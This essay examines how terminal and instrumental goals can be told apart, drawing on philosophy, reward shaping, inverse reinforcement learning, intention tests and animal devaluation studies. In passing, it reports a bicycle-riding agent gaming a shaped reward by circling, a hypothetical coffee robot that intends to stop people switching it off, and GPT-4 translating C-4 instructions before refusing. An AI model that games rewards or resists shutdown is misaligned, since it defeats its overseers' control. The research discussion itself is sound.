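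Frankfurt also thinks that wanting a thing for its own sake is not enough to give life a point. In *The Reasons of Love*, he complains that the notion of desire is "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp", and supplements it with caring and love. A man may want ice cream purely for the pleasure of eating it without caring about ice cream. A person who cares about something is committed to her desire for it and would not want to lose that desire. If Tom ate spinach for its own sake and a new medicine spoiled the taste, he would probably just eat something else. If a woman who watched birds for its own sake found that they no longer excited her, she might be alarmed and arrange a trip to the marshes with an old friend in the hope of getting her interest back.

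An obvious objection is that an end someone holds in order to avoid boredom isn't final. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* argues similarly that a person who must check that each of her ends helps to maximise utility can only be conditionally committed to them. She is therefore alienated even from the ends that matter most to who she is. If the birdwatcher kept checking whether birds were still an efficient remedy for boredom, we might doubt that she cared about birds.

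Frankfurt can answer that final ends are useful in this way only to people who don't pursue them for their usefulness. A lover, for example, benefits from loving only if he cares about the other person and not merely about the benefit. We can distinguish what a person's ends do for her from what she intends by pursuing them. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* also draws this contrast between structure and intention. Badhwar (1987) gives a related defence of friendship in *Friends as ends in themselves*, arguing that delight in a friend is part of loving her, not a separate goal that the love serves, so enjoying the friendship doesn't turn her into a means.

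Even so, Frankfurt's argument is mostly about why it is good to have final ends, and less about what having one consists in. His idea of caring explains more about the second question, but it applies only to some terminal goals, and probably not to Tom's. Having a final end also doesn't always prevent boredom. The father on night shifts has one that he cares about a great deal, and he may still be bored through his shift.

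### Choosing an end for one reason and pursuing it for another

Frankfurt's argument gives a bored person a reason to acquire some final end, but it isn't obvious how she could act on that reason. If she takes up the cello because she needs an interest, she seems to be playing it as a means to having an interest.

Schmidtz distinguishes a person's reason for adopting a goal from her reason for pursuing it. He describes Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but very much wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon in order to settle on one, but later she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

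A surgeon who wants only prestige loses her reason to operate if she stops caring about prestige. Kate's wish to settle on a career first led her to medicine, and it goes away because she has settled on one. Similarly, someone who has parked her car safely no longer has to secure it, though she may value having it as much as before. Kate's reasons for operating don't depend on her earlier wish, so she still has them when it is gone.

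Schmidtz holds that a person's reason for choosing a final end can differ from their reason for pursuing it. In his own case, he may have cultivated a love of writing because people who love to write do well at research universities, but it would be strange to infer that he must lose all desire to write on the day he retires. One might object that choosing something as a final end means judging it to be good in itself, so the two reasons must be the same. But whether people's reasons change in this way is a question about human psychology, which the definition of "final end" can't settle.

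Helen could do something similar. Schmidtz notes that people might be healthier if they ate broccoli just for the taste. If Helen finds her regime hard to keep up, she could look for recipes in the hope of coming to like spinach. She would acquire the taste for the sake of her health, but could then eat spinach without thinking about it, as Tom does. Her case would still differ from Kate's. Kate no longer wants to find a career, because she has found one, whereas Helen would still want to be healthy, and this would remain a reason for having the taste.

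However, neither of them can simply decide to have a new final end. Schmidtz says that people often grow into their ends by habit, and that nobody comes to love a person by an act of will. People acquire some ends without choosing them, and goals can also change their status without anyone intending it. His argument requires only that someone can take steps toward an end for one reason and later pursue it for another.

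Schmidtz himself raises a more difficult objection. Kate can finish choosing a career, but she may never finish looking for things to live for. Perhaps, then, she operates on patients and loves her husband as a continuing means to having something to live for. If so, that is her only final end, and everything Schmidtz calls a final end is really a means to it.

He replies that some people do have enough to live for, and would turn down a new project because they are already fully occupied. But his main argument is about what happens if Kate's husband dies. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, her devotion should end when it stops serving that purpose, and she should start looking for someone else. She doesn't, and can't, because she was devoted to him in particular.

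This evidence is good but not conclusive. Nobody could replace Kate's husband, but Tenen's example of Candace shows that a person can regard something as irreplaceable and still value it only for what it contributes. Kate's devotion might outlast its purpose just because attachments take time to fade, and Schmidtz allows that she may eventually want to find another husband. The evidence would be stronger if she kept doing things for his sake that gave her nothing to live for, such as quietly paying off a debt that had troubled him. She would then be acting on a reason that doesn't come from the general goal.

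Schmidtz also uses maieutic ends to argue that every end can have a justification. People start out with an instinct to survive. Having things to live for strengthens their will to survive, which gives them a reason to look for such things and so to choose particular final ends. Those ends then give survival a point, because people need to be alive to pursue them. Frankfurt holds that a person can't ask what to care about unless she already cares about something. Schmidtz accepts that she needs a starting point, but compares it to a launching pad that a rocket leaves behind.

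This circle is compatible with the regress argument because it includes reasons for choosing ends as well as reasons for pursuing them. When Kate operates on a patient this morning, her reasons can still end with surgery. The further reasons Schmidtz gives explain why she did well to become someone whose reasons end there.

### What the accounts predict

In each pair below, both people want the thing in question. The predictions are about what they do if their circumstances change, assuming that neither has some other reason to act the same way.

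| Account | Two people who want the same thing | How they would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tenen: reasons that don't come from wanting the thing to contribute to something else | Candace wants to find the ring for her partner's happiness, and he values it for its own sake | If the ring no longer made him happy, she would have no reason to search, but he still might |
| Sylvan: acting for the sake of a value, or doing something as part of a valued activity | One man builds a toy house for fun, and another has promised one to his son | Only the second would accept a finished house |
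| Frankfurt: caring about an end that gives activity a point | One birdwatcher merely enjoys watching birds, and another cares about it | If the interest began to fade, only the second would try to revive it |
| Schmidtz: pursuing an end for itself, whatever the reason for adopting it | One surgeon operates only for prestige, and Kate took up surgery because she needed a career | The first would lose her reason to operate if she stopped wanting prestige, while Kate keeps hers after her wish to find a career has gone |

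## Where utility and reward functions draw the line

Decision theorists use numbers to describe what an agent wants. Their models seem to separate terminal goals from instrumental ones without relying on feelings, reasons or what people say they want. If the models do separate them, the distinction could be precise even though it is vague in ordinary English.

### Outcomes have utility, actions have expected utility

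In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes a simple decision-maker. It has a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. In his example, his sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She will live with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin, and 0.3 if he doesn't. An action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3.

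Yudkowsky thinks utilities and expected utilities are as different in kind as wind speeds and temperatures, though all of them are numbers. He compares utilities and expected utilities to types in a programming language, where using one type in place of another causes an error. Terminal values belong to outcomes, while penicillin has only an expected utility, which it would lose if he came to believe that it caused pneumonia.

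Yudkowsky uses the distinction against a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, because the philosopher has switched from the utility of outcomes to the expected utility of actions. This decision-maker always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so the reply would be true whether the mother cared about her son or only about her own state of mind.

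However, this model contains no instrumental goals, because actions lead straight to outcomes. Yudkowsky brings them back by adding a network of causes. If being in the car usually leads to being at the supermarket, however one got into the car, a person can save effort by planning to get into the car and working out the details later. Instrumental value is then a shortcut in the calculation, which the person should drop where it fails. For example, someone who wanted to drive to the supermarket would not get into the car by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

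### Choosing the outcomes

Yudkowsky deals with the black hole by treating his sister's recovery and the end of the Earth as a single outcome. A modeller could use a much cruder list of outcomes, with only "Helen eats spinach" and "Helen eats something else", and give the first a utility of 1. The model would predict Helen's lunches quite well, but it would treat spinach as a terminal value.

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a similar problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may think of the cars as the consequences of his choice. But the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm. In a more detailed model, then, buying the convertible is a gamble with further consequences.

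We could avoid this by making each outcome a whole history of the world. But then the utility function would assign one number to each history, without marking any part of it as terminal. Helen's lunches, blood tests and old age would all be parts of the same outcome.

We can still compare histories. If two histories differ only in whether Helen eats spinach, and they have the same utility, she presumably doesn't want spinach for its own sake. For Tom, the utilities would differ. This works well if the utility of a history is the sum of contributions from its parts, but it isn't always such a sum. Suppose a pair of gloves is worth 10 to someone, and a single glove is worth nothing. She doesn't want the left glove as a means to having the right one. We can say she wants the pair, but we can't divide the 10 between the gloves.

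John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to infer a person's utilities from her choices. If her preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, they determine her utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. In principle, then, we could measure the utility of each history for Helen by offering her gambles. But we need to know how she compares being healthy and eating spinach to being equally healthy without it. If spinach is what keeps her healthy, she will never face that choice, and we can only ask her to imagine it.

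### Reward and value

Researchers in reinforcement learning train agents by rewarding them. They model an agent's history as a series of separate steps, and in each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to another state. The reward function r assigns a number directly to a state or a move, regardless of what follows. The value function V gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward. The discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away counts as 9 now.

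The reward function gives content to the word "locally" in Arbital's definition of a terminal preference, because r is a local number and V includes the distant consequences. If the agent follows a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the two are related by

V = r + γPV

Here P contains the probabilities of moving between states under that policy, so PV is the average value of the next state.

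Suppose nothing is rewarded, so r = 0 everywhere and V = γPV. Take the state whose value is furthest from zero, and call that distance M. Its value is γ times an average of other values, none of which is further than M from zero, so M cannot be greater than γM. If γ is below 1, M must be 0, and every state has a value of zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same fact in terms of matrices. The matrix I − γP always has an inverse, so each assignment of rewards to states goes with exactly one value function.

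This is the formal counterpart of the claim that a means has only the importance it gets from its end. The proof assumes that some state has the value furthest from zero, and an endless chain may have no such state. Consider the family whose members keep up a house only to pass it on. Suppose nobody receives a reward, and the house is worth 1 to the first owner, about 1.11 to the second and so on, so that each value is 0.9 times the next. By the fortieth owner, the house would have to be worth about 61. Under the equation, an endless chain of means can have value only if that value grows without limit.

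The proof also fails if γ is 1, because M can then equal γM without being zero. Suppose that the runner wants running and fitness only for the sake of each other, and does not discount the future. The equation then requires only that V(running) = V(fitness). Both values could be 7 with no reward anywhere, but they could also both be 0 or −300, so the loop doesn't explain why running matters to her as much as it does. The total reward she receives is still zero, so 7 satisfies the equation but isn't a value in the original sense. Researchers who don't discount usually exclude such loops. For example, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) assumes that every policy eventually leads to a final state from which the agent gains no further rewards.

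### Moving reward from one step to another

An agent's reward function may reward things other than its terminal goals, because engineers often add rewards to guide an agent toward a goal. Only some of these additions change what the agent does.

Klassen quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 used reinforcement learning to train an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward again each time it turned toward the goal.

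In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of adding rewards that avoids this, now known as potential-based reward shaping. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. A cyclist gains when she moves to a state with a higher potential, but has to give the gain back if she returns.

To see why the best behaviour stays the same, we can add up these extra rewards along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each by how long the agent waits for it:

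[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does every later term, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Every plan that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, so the best plan is still best. The course notes *Inverse RL* also give a converse, that shaping is the only way to add rewards without changing the best behaviour in any environment.

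Suppose that Helen is at home and can go out for a salad, which will make her healthy. The discount factor is 0.9, and her only reward is 10 for the step from the salad to health. The value of going is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. We shape this reward function by setting Φ(Salad) = 10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Getting the salad then has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and becoming healthy has a reward of 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. The value of going is 9 + 0.9 × 0, which is still 9. The original function rewards only becoming healthy, while the shaped one rewards only getting the salad. If terminal goals were whatever gets rewarded, Helen would have a different terminal goal in each case, but she would act the same way.

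If salad stops making her healthy, going out for one is worth 0 under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, she still gets 9 for the salad but loses 10 at the next step, so the total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Becoming healthy would have earned her 10, offsetting that loss.

We can compare these reward functions with one for Tom, who gets 9 for the salad itself and never has to give it back. Suppose each of them could instead stay at home with a book, for a reward of 6.

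| | Helen, original rewards | Helen, shaped rewards | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to salad | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Salad to healthy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Salad to unwell | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Home to book | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Value of going out, if salad leads to health | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of going out, if it doesn't | 0 | 0 | 9 |

As long as salad leads to health, Helen and Tom both go out for it. Once it no longer does, Helen stays at home under either of her reward functions, but Tom still goes out. His rewards differ from Helen's shaped ones only on the step from salad to being unwell, which never happened while salad led to health.

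Shaping can even remove the reward from every step Helen takes. If we also set Φ(Home) = 9, getting the salad and becoming healthy both have a reward of 0, while staying at home with the book has a reward of 6 − 9 = −3. She still goes out and pursues her health exactly as before, because staying home is worse. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that when each state's potential equals its value, as it does here, the new value function is zero everywhere.

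Watching her learn might not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how valuable its actions are. If those estimates come from the same potential as the shaping rewards, both agents revise their estimates in the same way throughout learning. Under a broad range of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. An observer who saw a beginner drawn to salads could not tell whether she was being rewarded for choosing them or had started out expecting them to be good.

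### What behaviour can hide

These results partly support the worry that terminal goals are undetectable. As long as Helen's discount factor stays the same, her original and shaped rewards lead to the same choices, whatever effects salad has on her. Saying that her reward comes at the salad is therefore a choice of description, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit, and explains nothing about her choices.

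The difference between Helen and Tom is hidden for another reason, because they act alike as long as salad leads to health. They would act differently in a severance test, in which salad no longer has its usual effects. The undetectability doubt rests on mistaking a difference that no one has yet observed for no difference.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how much an agent's behaviour in a single environment reveals about its rewards when the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its choices reveal how much better one action is than another. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less. For instance, a reward function that gave every action the same reward would fit anything the agent did, because every action would be optimal.

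Even for the more revealing agents, they prove that we can choose any numbers we like as the values v(s) of the states, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed behaviour. It is

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ is the size of its bonus for variety, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The last two terms are shaping again, with −v as the potential.

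Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With ten states and four actions in each, an observer has to find 40 rewards. The frequencies of the four actions in each state must add up to 1, so only three of them are independent, which gives 30 independent observations in all. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved essentially the same result in 2002 for models of how people make choices over time.

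In the table for Helen and Tom, the reward can also depend on where an action leads. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this gives an observer more to be uncertain about. Besides shaping the rewards, we can change them in any way that preserves the average reward for each action in each state, including any change to the reward for a step that never happens. We can turn Helen's original rewards into Tom's by shaping them and then changing −10 to 0 on a step that has never happened.

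We could offer Helen gambles over whole lives, as von Neumann and Morgenstern suggest, but her choices would still leave much of this open. Skalse and colleagues prove that such preferences determine her rewards only up to a choice of unit, changes to steps she could never reach, and shaping with the same potential at every possible starting point. Helen always starts from home, so the potential in her case meets this last condition.

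They do find one kind of evidence that would reveal the reward for every possible step. Suppose that Helen compares fragments of a life, and that her chance of choosing the worse one rises, by a particular formula, as the two get closer in reward. We could ask her repeatedly whether she prefers a single step, getting a salad, to no steps at all, and calculate the reward for that step from how often she says yes. But this assumes that she ignores anything that follows the step. If she says yes because she is thinking of her health, we will wrongly assign the reward to getting the salad itself and conclude that she is like Tom.

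### When an observer can recover the reward

Helen's original and shaped rewards lead to different choices if she becomes less patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, going out for the salad is worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the original rewards, so she stays at home with her book. Under the shaped rewards it is still worth 9, because the 9 comes at once. If salad no longer led to health, she would be like a borrower who now cares less about repaying a loan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves in general that evidence that cannot rule out shaping at one discount factor cannot always determine which behaviour is best at another.

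An observer can exploit this. Cao and colleagues consider two agents of the kind they study with the same rewards but different discount factors, or in environments where actions have different effects. In their model, rewards depend on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. They prove that if any reward function fits both agents' behaviour, it is unique up to adding a constant, provided the following equation holds for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant:

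w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

The symbols with tildes belong to the second agent. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the condition fails, we can shape the rewards with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and end up with the same new reward function in both. Agents in both environments would behave as before, so we could not tell the old rewards from the new. Cao and colleagues expect the condition to hold if the agents' actions have sufficiently varied effects.

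An experimenter can learn more about an agent's reward function by designing environments than by waiting for them to change. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if she can choose what every action leads to, she needs only a small number of experiments to recover as much of the reward function as is theoretically possible.

Without the requirement that rewards not depend on where an action leads, changing the environment would never separate Helen's original rewards from her shaped ones, because the two agree in all environments with the same discount factor. Skalse and colleagues also prove that evidence from one environment may place no constraint on the average reward for an action in another environment where the action has different effects. An observer who had only seen salad lead to health would have no basis for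 predicting what Helen would do if it didn't, unless he assumed something about what her rewards depend on.

The natural assumption that rewards depend only on states rules out many kinds of shaping, but not all. Suppose that members of a club can reach the card room only through the dining room, and everyone who dines goes on to play cards. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward for dining and subtract 10 from the reward for cards without changing what the members do. However long we watch them, we can't tell whether they come for the food or the cards. But if diners could also go straight home, we could learn something from how many of them did.

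Cao and colleagues make this exact by counting two states as linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a series of such links connects them. If each action always has the same result, or there are enough actions with different effects, an observer can recover rewards on states, up to a constant, if and only if all the states are linked. In the club, the card room is not linked to any other room until diners can go somewhere else.

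In these models life never ends, so adding a constant such as 100 to the reward for every state would not change any of Helen's choices. We therefore can't discover from her choices that salad has no reward of its own for her, only that it has no more than some other state. "She doesn't want salad for its own sake" then means that, apart from what they lead to, she would not choose eating salad over reading a book.

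We can sometimes predict behaviour without recovering the reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes cases where watching several agents is enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even though the observed agents' rewards remain uncertain. This matters to engineers who want machines to learn rewards from human choices.

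The identifiability theorems also assume that we know how the agent chooses, and that both we and the agent know what its actions lead to. Skalse and colleagues admit that people rarely choose in the ways these models assume. If a newspaper reports that spinach has no effect on health and a neighbour sees Tom eating it the next day, the neighbour would also need to find out whether Tom had read the newspaper.

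## What an agent does when a goal is cut off from its consequences

Suppose Helen eats spinach for her health and Tom eats it for the taste. Both then read in the newspaper that spinach has no effect on health, and both believe it. Helen will probably switch to a lunch she likes better, while Tom carries on as before. This difference is the main defence of the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. An instrumental goal depends on a belief about what it will lead to, so it should lapse when the agent gives up that belief, whereas a terminal goal does not depend on any such belief.

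Helen's goal can also be mistaken in a way that Tom's can't. If the newspaper is right, she was wrong to pursue spinach, given what she wanted it for. No discovery about vitamins could show that Tom was wrong to like the taste. His liking might conflict with his other goals, but then the fault would be in the combination of goals.

The argument meets the standard for explanatory content because it specifies in advance a circumstance in which Helen and Tom would act differently. It needs care, though, because terminal goals can depend on beliefs too. The admirer of Princess Diana's dress values it for its own sake, but she would lose interest if her belief about its origin changed and she learned that it was a replica. Only a change in beliefs about the dress's consequences would distinguish her from someone who wants it as a means.

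The argument also shows only that Helen's goal *should* lapse. She may keep eating spinach because she has five bags in the freezer, or because she puts it in her basket on Fridays without thinking. A neighbour who judged only by whether she stopped would see her eating it the following week and wrongly conclude that she was like Tom.

### Moving the mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal test. It defines agents as systems that would change what they do if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay that size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

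Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it slips and ends up on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. So it goes right.

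An observer can't tell from this whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand square. Suppose an experimenter makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and gives it time to learn this. Going left now takes it to the right-hand square 75% of the time and to the cheese 70% of the time, so it goes left. The mouse changes direction when the ice changes, which shows that it cares where it ends up. But it would do the same whether it wanted the square for its own sake or for the cheese.

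The experimenter then gives the mouse cheese half the time wherever it ends up, so reaching the right-hand square no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. A mouse that only wants cheese no longer has a reason to change direction when the ice changes, but a mouse that likes the right-hand square still has one.

| Chance of slipping | Where the cheese is | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Chance of cheese if it goes right | A mouse that wants cheese | A mouse that wants the right-hand square |
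|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Usually on the right | 30% | 70% | Goes right | Goes right |
| 75% | Usually on the right | 70% | 30% | Goes left | Goes left |
| 25% | Wherever the mouse is, half the time | 50% | 50% | Has no reason to choose | Goes right |
| 75% | Wherever the mouse is, half the time | 50% | 50% | Has no reason to choose | Goes left |

In the severance test in the last two rows, the mouse that wants cheese stops adapting once its position no longer affects whether it gets any. This shows that position is an instrumental goal for that mouse. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent with equally good options always picks the same one. Without that assumption, the mouse might change direction for no reason and seem to care about the square.

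To state the test generally, they give each variable a *mechanism*, which is the rule for how it depends on whatever affects it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its own decision rule. An agent making a decision D cares about W for its own sake if two things are true:

1. The decision rule for D still responds to changes in the mechanism for W, even when nothing that W normally affects depends on W any longer.
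2. The decision rule for D stops responding when nothing depends on D any longer.

The first condition excludes the mouse's position, and the second excludes things that change for reasons unconnected with their effects. For example, the ice on a pond thickens in colder winters, but it would do so even if its thickness affected nothing.

The cheese meets both conditions. If the experimenter moves it so that it is usually on the left, the mouse goes left. Nothing in the model depends on the cheese, so it has no consequences to cut off. Kenton and colleagues prove that an experimenter who could make all the necessary changes would correctly identify an agent's decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that the agent knows about every change and always makes the best choice available.

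Helen's neighbour could run a similar test. Once Helen and Tom both believe that spinach has no effect on health, the neighbour could wait until the greengrocer stops selling it and see who takes the bus to the market across town. Helen might finish the bags in her freezer, but she would have no reason to take the bus. The result would also be the same however we use reward shaping to redescribe Helen's rewards, because it depends only on what she does.

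### Guaranteeing an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a related thought experiment to define intention. Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow. In general, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome.

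This definition distinguishes what an agent is trying to do from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if her car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

The test doesn't distinguish ends from means, and Ward and colleagues don't want it to. In another of their examples, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off first, because it would skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed. Similarly, Helen and Tom both intend to eat spinach, since either would stay at home if someone brought it round.

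We can separate them by guaranteeing a later outcome instead. If Helen's health were assured whatever she had for lunch, she would lose interest in spinach, while Tom would not. Like the newspaper report, this works because spinach would make no difference to Helen's health.

People often have several reasons for doing something, which makes guarantees harder to interpret. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives money to charity to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and none of these reasons would be enough by itself. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 6. Giving is then worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were guaranteed the lower tax either way, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still give. The same is true of her other two reasons, so an experimenter who guaranteed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

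If two of the benefits were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, and Alice would stop giving. Ward and colleagues therefore look for sets of outcomes that contain nothing unnecessary and that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good. Each of her three reasons for giving belongs to such a set. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but removing it from any set would make no difference, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

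The definition depends on what an agent believes and wants, which can be hard to find out, especially for a machine. So Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to programs that earlier researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of a program that had trained on normal levels, it continued to the far right anyway. A program that had trained with coins in various places went for the coin and no longer headed for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second program intended to get the coin.

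Guaranteeing an outcome can also accidentally change something else that affects the agent's behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour when told the user already knew how. But perhaps it hadn't connected the instructions with C-4 until the user mentioned it, or perhaps the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Preference tests on language models have the same problem, since a prompt that changes one consequence may also change how the model interprets the situation.

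### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

An agent may also keep doing something that no longer leads to anything it wants, without wanting to do it for its own sake. Psychologists have studied this in rats for more than forty years.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then put the rats off one of the foods by letting them eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they ran an extinction test, in which the rats could press the lever but it no longer delivered food. Because no food arrived, the rats could not learn during the test that pressing produced something they now disliked. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

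The rats that had gone off the food they used to work for pressed the lever less than those that had gone off the free food. This suggests that the rats had been pressing it to get that particular food. If illness had just made them less active, it should have affected both groups equally.

Adams reported a different result the following year for rats with more training. Rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses pressed less after he put them off the food, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues define habits as actions that are insensitive to the current value of their outcome, whereas goal-directed actions depend on what the animal knows about that value.

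In more recent experiments, rats kept pressing levers for food after losing their appetite for it. *Stimulus control of habits* describes twenty rats that had learned to press a different lever for each of two signals. Half received lithium chloride and soon ate far fewer of the sugar pellets they had worked for. When tested without pellets, they still pressed the correct lever about as often as the rats given salt water. Once the lever delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the others. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that also kept pressing a lever for food they had gone off, but checked the food tray less often.

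If persistence were enough to show that an agent had a terminal goal, these rats would count as pressing the lever for its own sake. A severance test can avoid this mistake by looking for adaptation. Suppose the lever jammed, and a rat could only get it to go down by pulling a chain. A rat that wanted the lever to go down would have a reason to learn to use the chain even if no food ever came, but a rat that pressed out of habit would not. The same applies to Helen if she is still buying spinach on Fridays a month after reading the newspaper. Habit may explain why she buys it, but it is unlikely to explain her taking the bus to the market.

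Rats can also persist because they don't yet know that something has lost its value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed just as much as before, unless they had already had a chance to eat the pellets while less hungry. Rats apparently have to learn that food is worth less to them when they are full. Before running a severance test, an experimenter therefore needs to check that the agent knows what has changed.

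Long training can turn an agent's behaviour into a habit, but it doesn't always. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, putting rats off alcohol after extended training had no significant effect on how much they pressed for it in any of three groups, with p-values of 0.35, 0.66 and 0.85. But after at least a hundred sessions, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed much less for alcohol if they had just been able to drink some. Individual rats also varied, and some became more sensitive to the value of alcohol as training went on. How rats earn their food also seems to matter, since habits form more readily when the reward depends on how much time has passed than when it depends on how often the rat presses.

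### Why people help a stranger

Helping is the hardest human case. When a woman helps a stranger in trouble, she may want the stranger to be all right, or only to feel better herself. Asking her might not settle it, because she may not know. The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to find out which by experiment.

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues asked 44 female students to watch a young woman, Elaine, on what they thought was live television. Elaine appeared to be receiving electric shocks during a memory task and to find them very unpleasant. She explained that she had once had a bad accident with an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

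Before this, each student had read a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of them, her values and interests were much like their own, which the researchers expected to increase their empathy for her. To vary how easily the students could escape, the researchers told half of them that they would have to watch only the first two rounds, so anyone who refused to help could leave. The others would have to watch to the end. The table gives the proportion in each group of eleven who agreed to take Elaine's place.

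| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to watch to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was different from them (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was similar to them (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

If the students wanted only to stop feeling upset by what they saw, leaving would have worked as well as helping and would have spared them the shocks. In Ward and colleagues' terms, another action would also have produced the outcome the students intended. This seems to describe the students with low empathy, most of whom helped only when they couldn't leave, but it doesn't describe those with high empathy, who helped at least as often when they could. The groups were small, and the difference between 91% and 82% is a single student, but Toi and Batson found a similar pattern in 1982 when the person needing help was a student who had broken her legs in a car accident.

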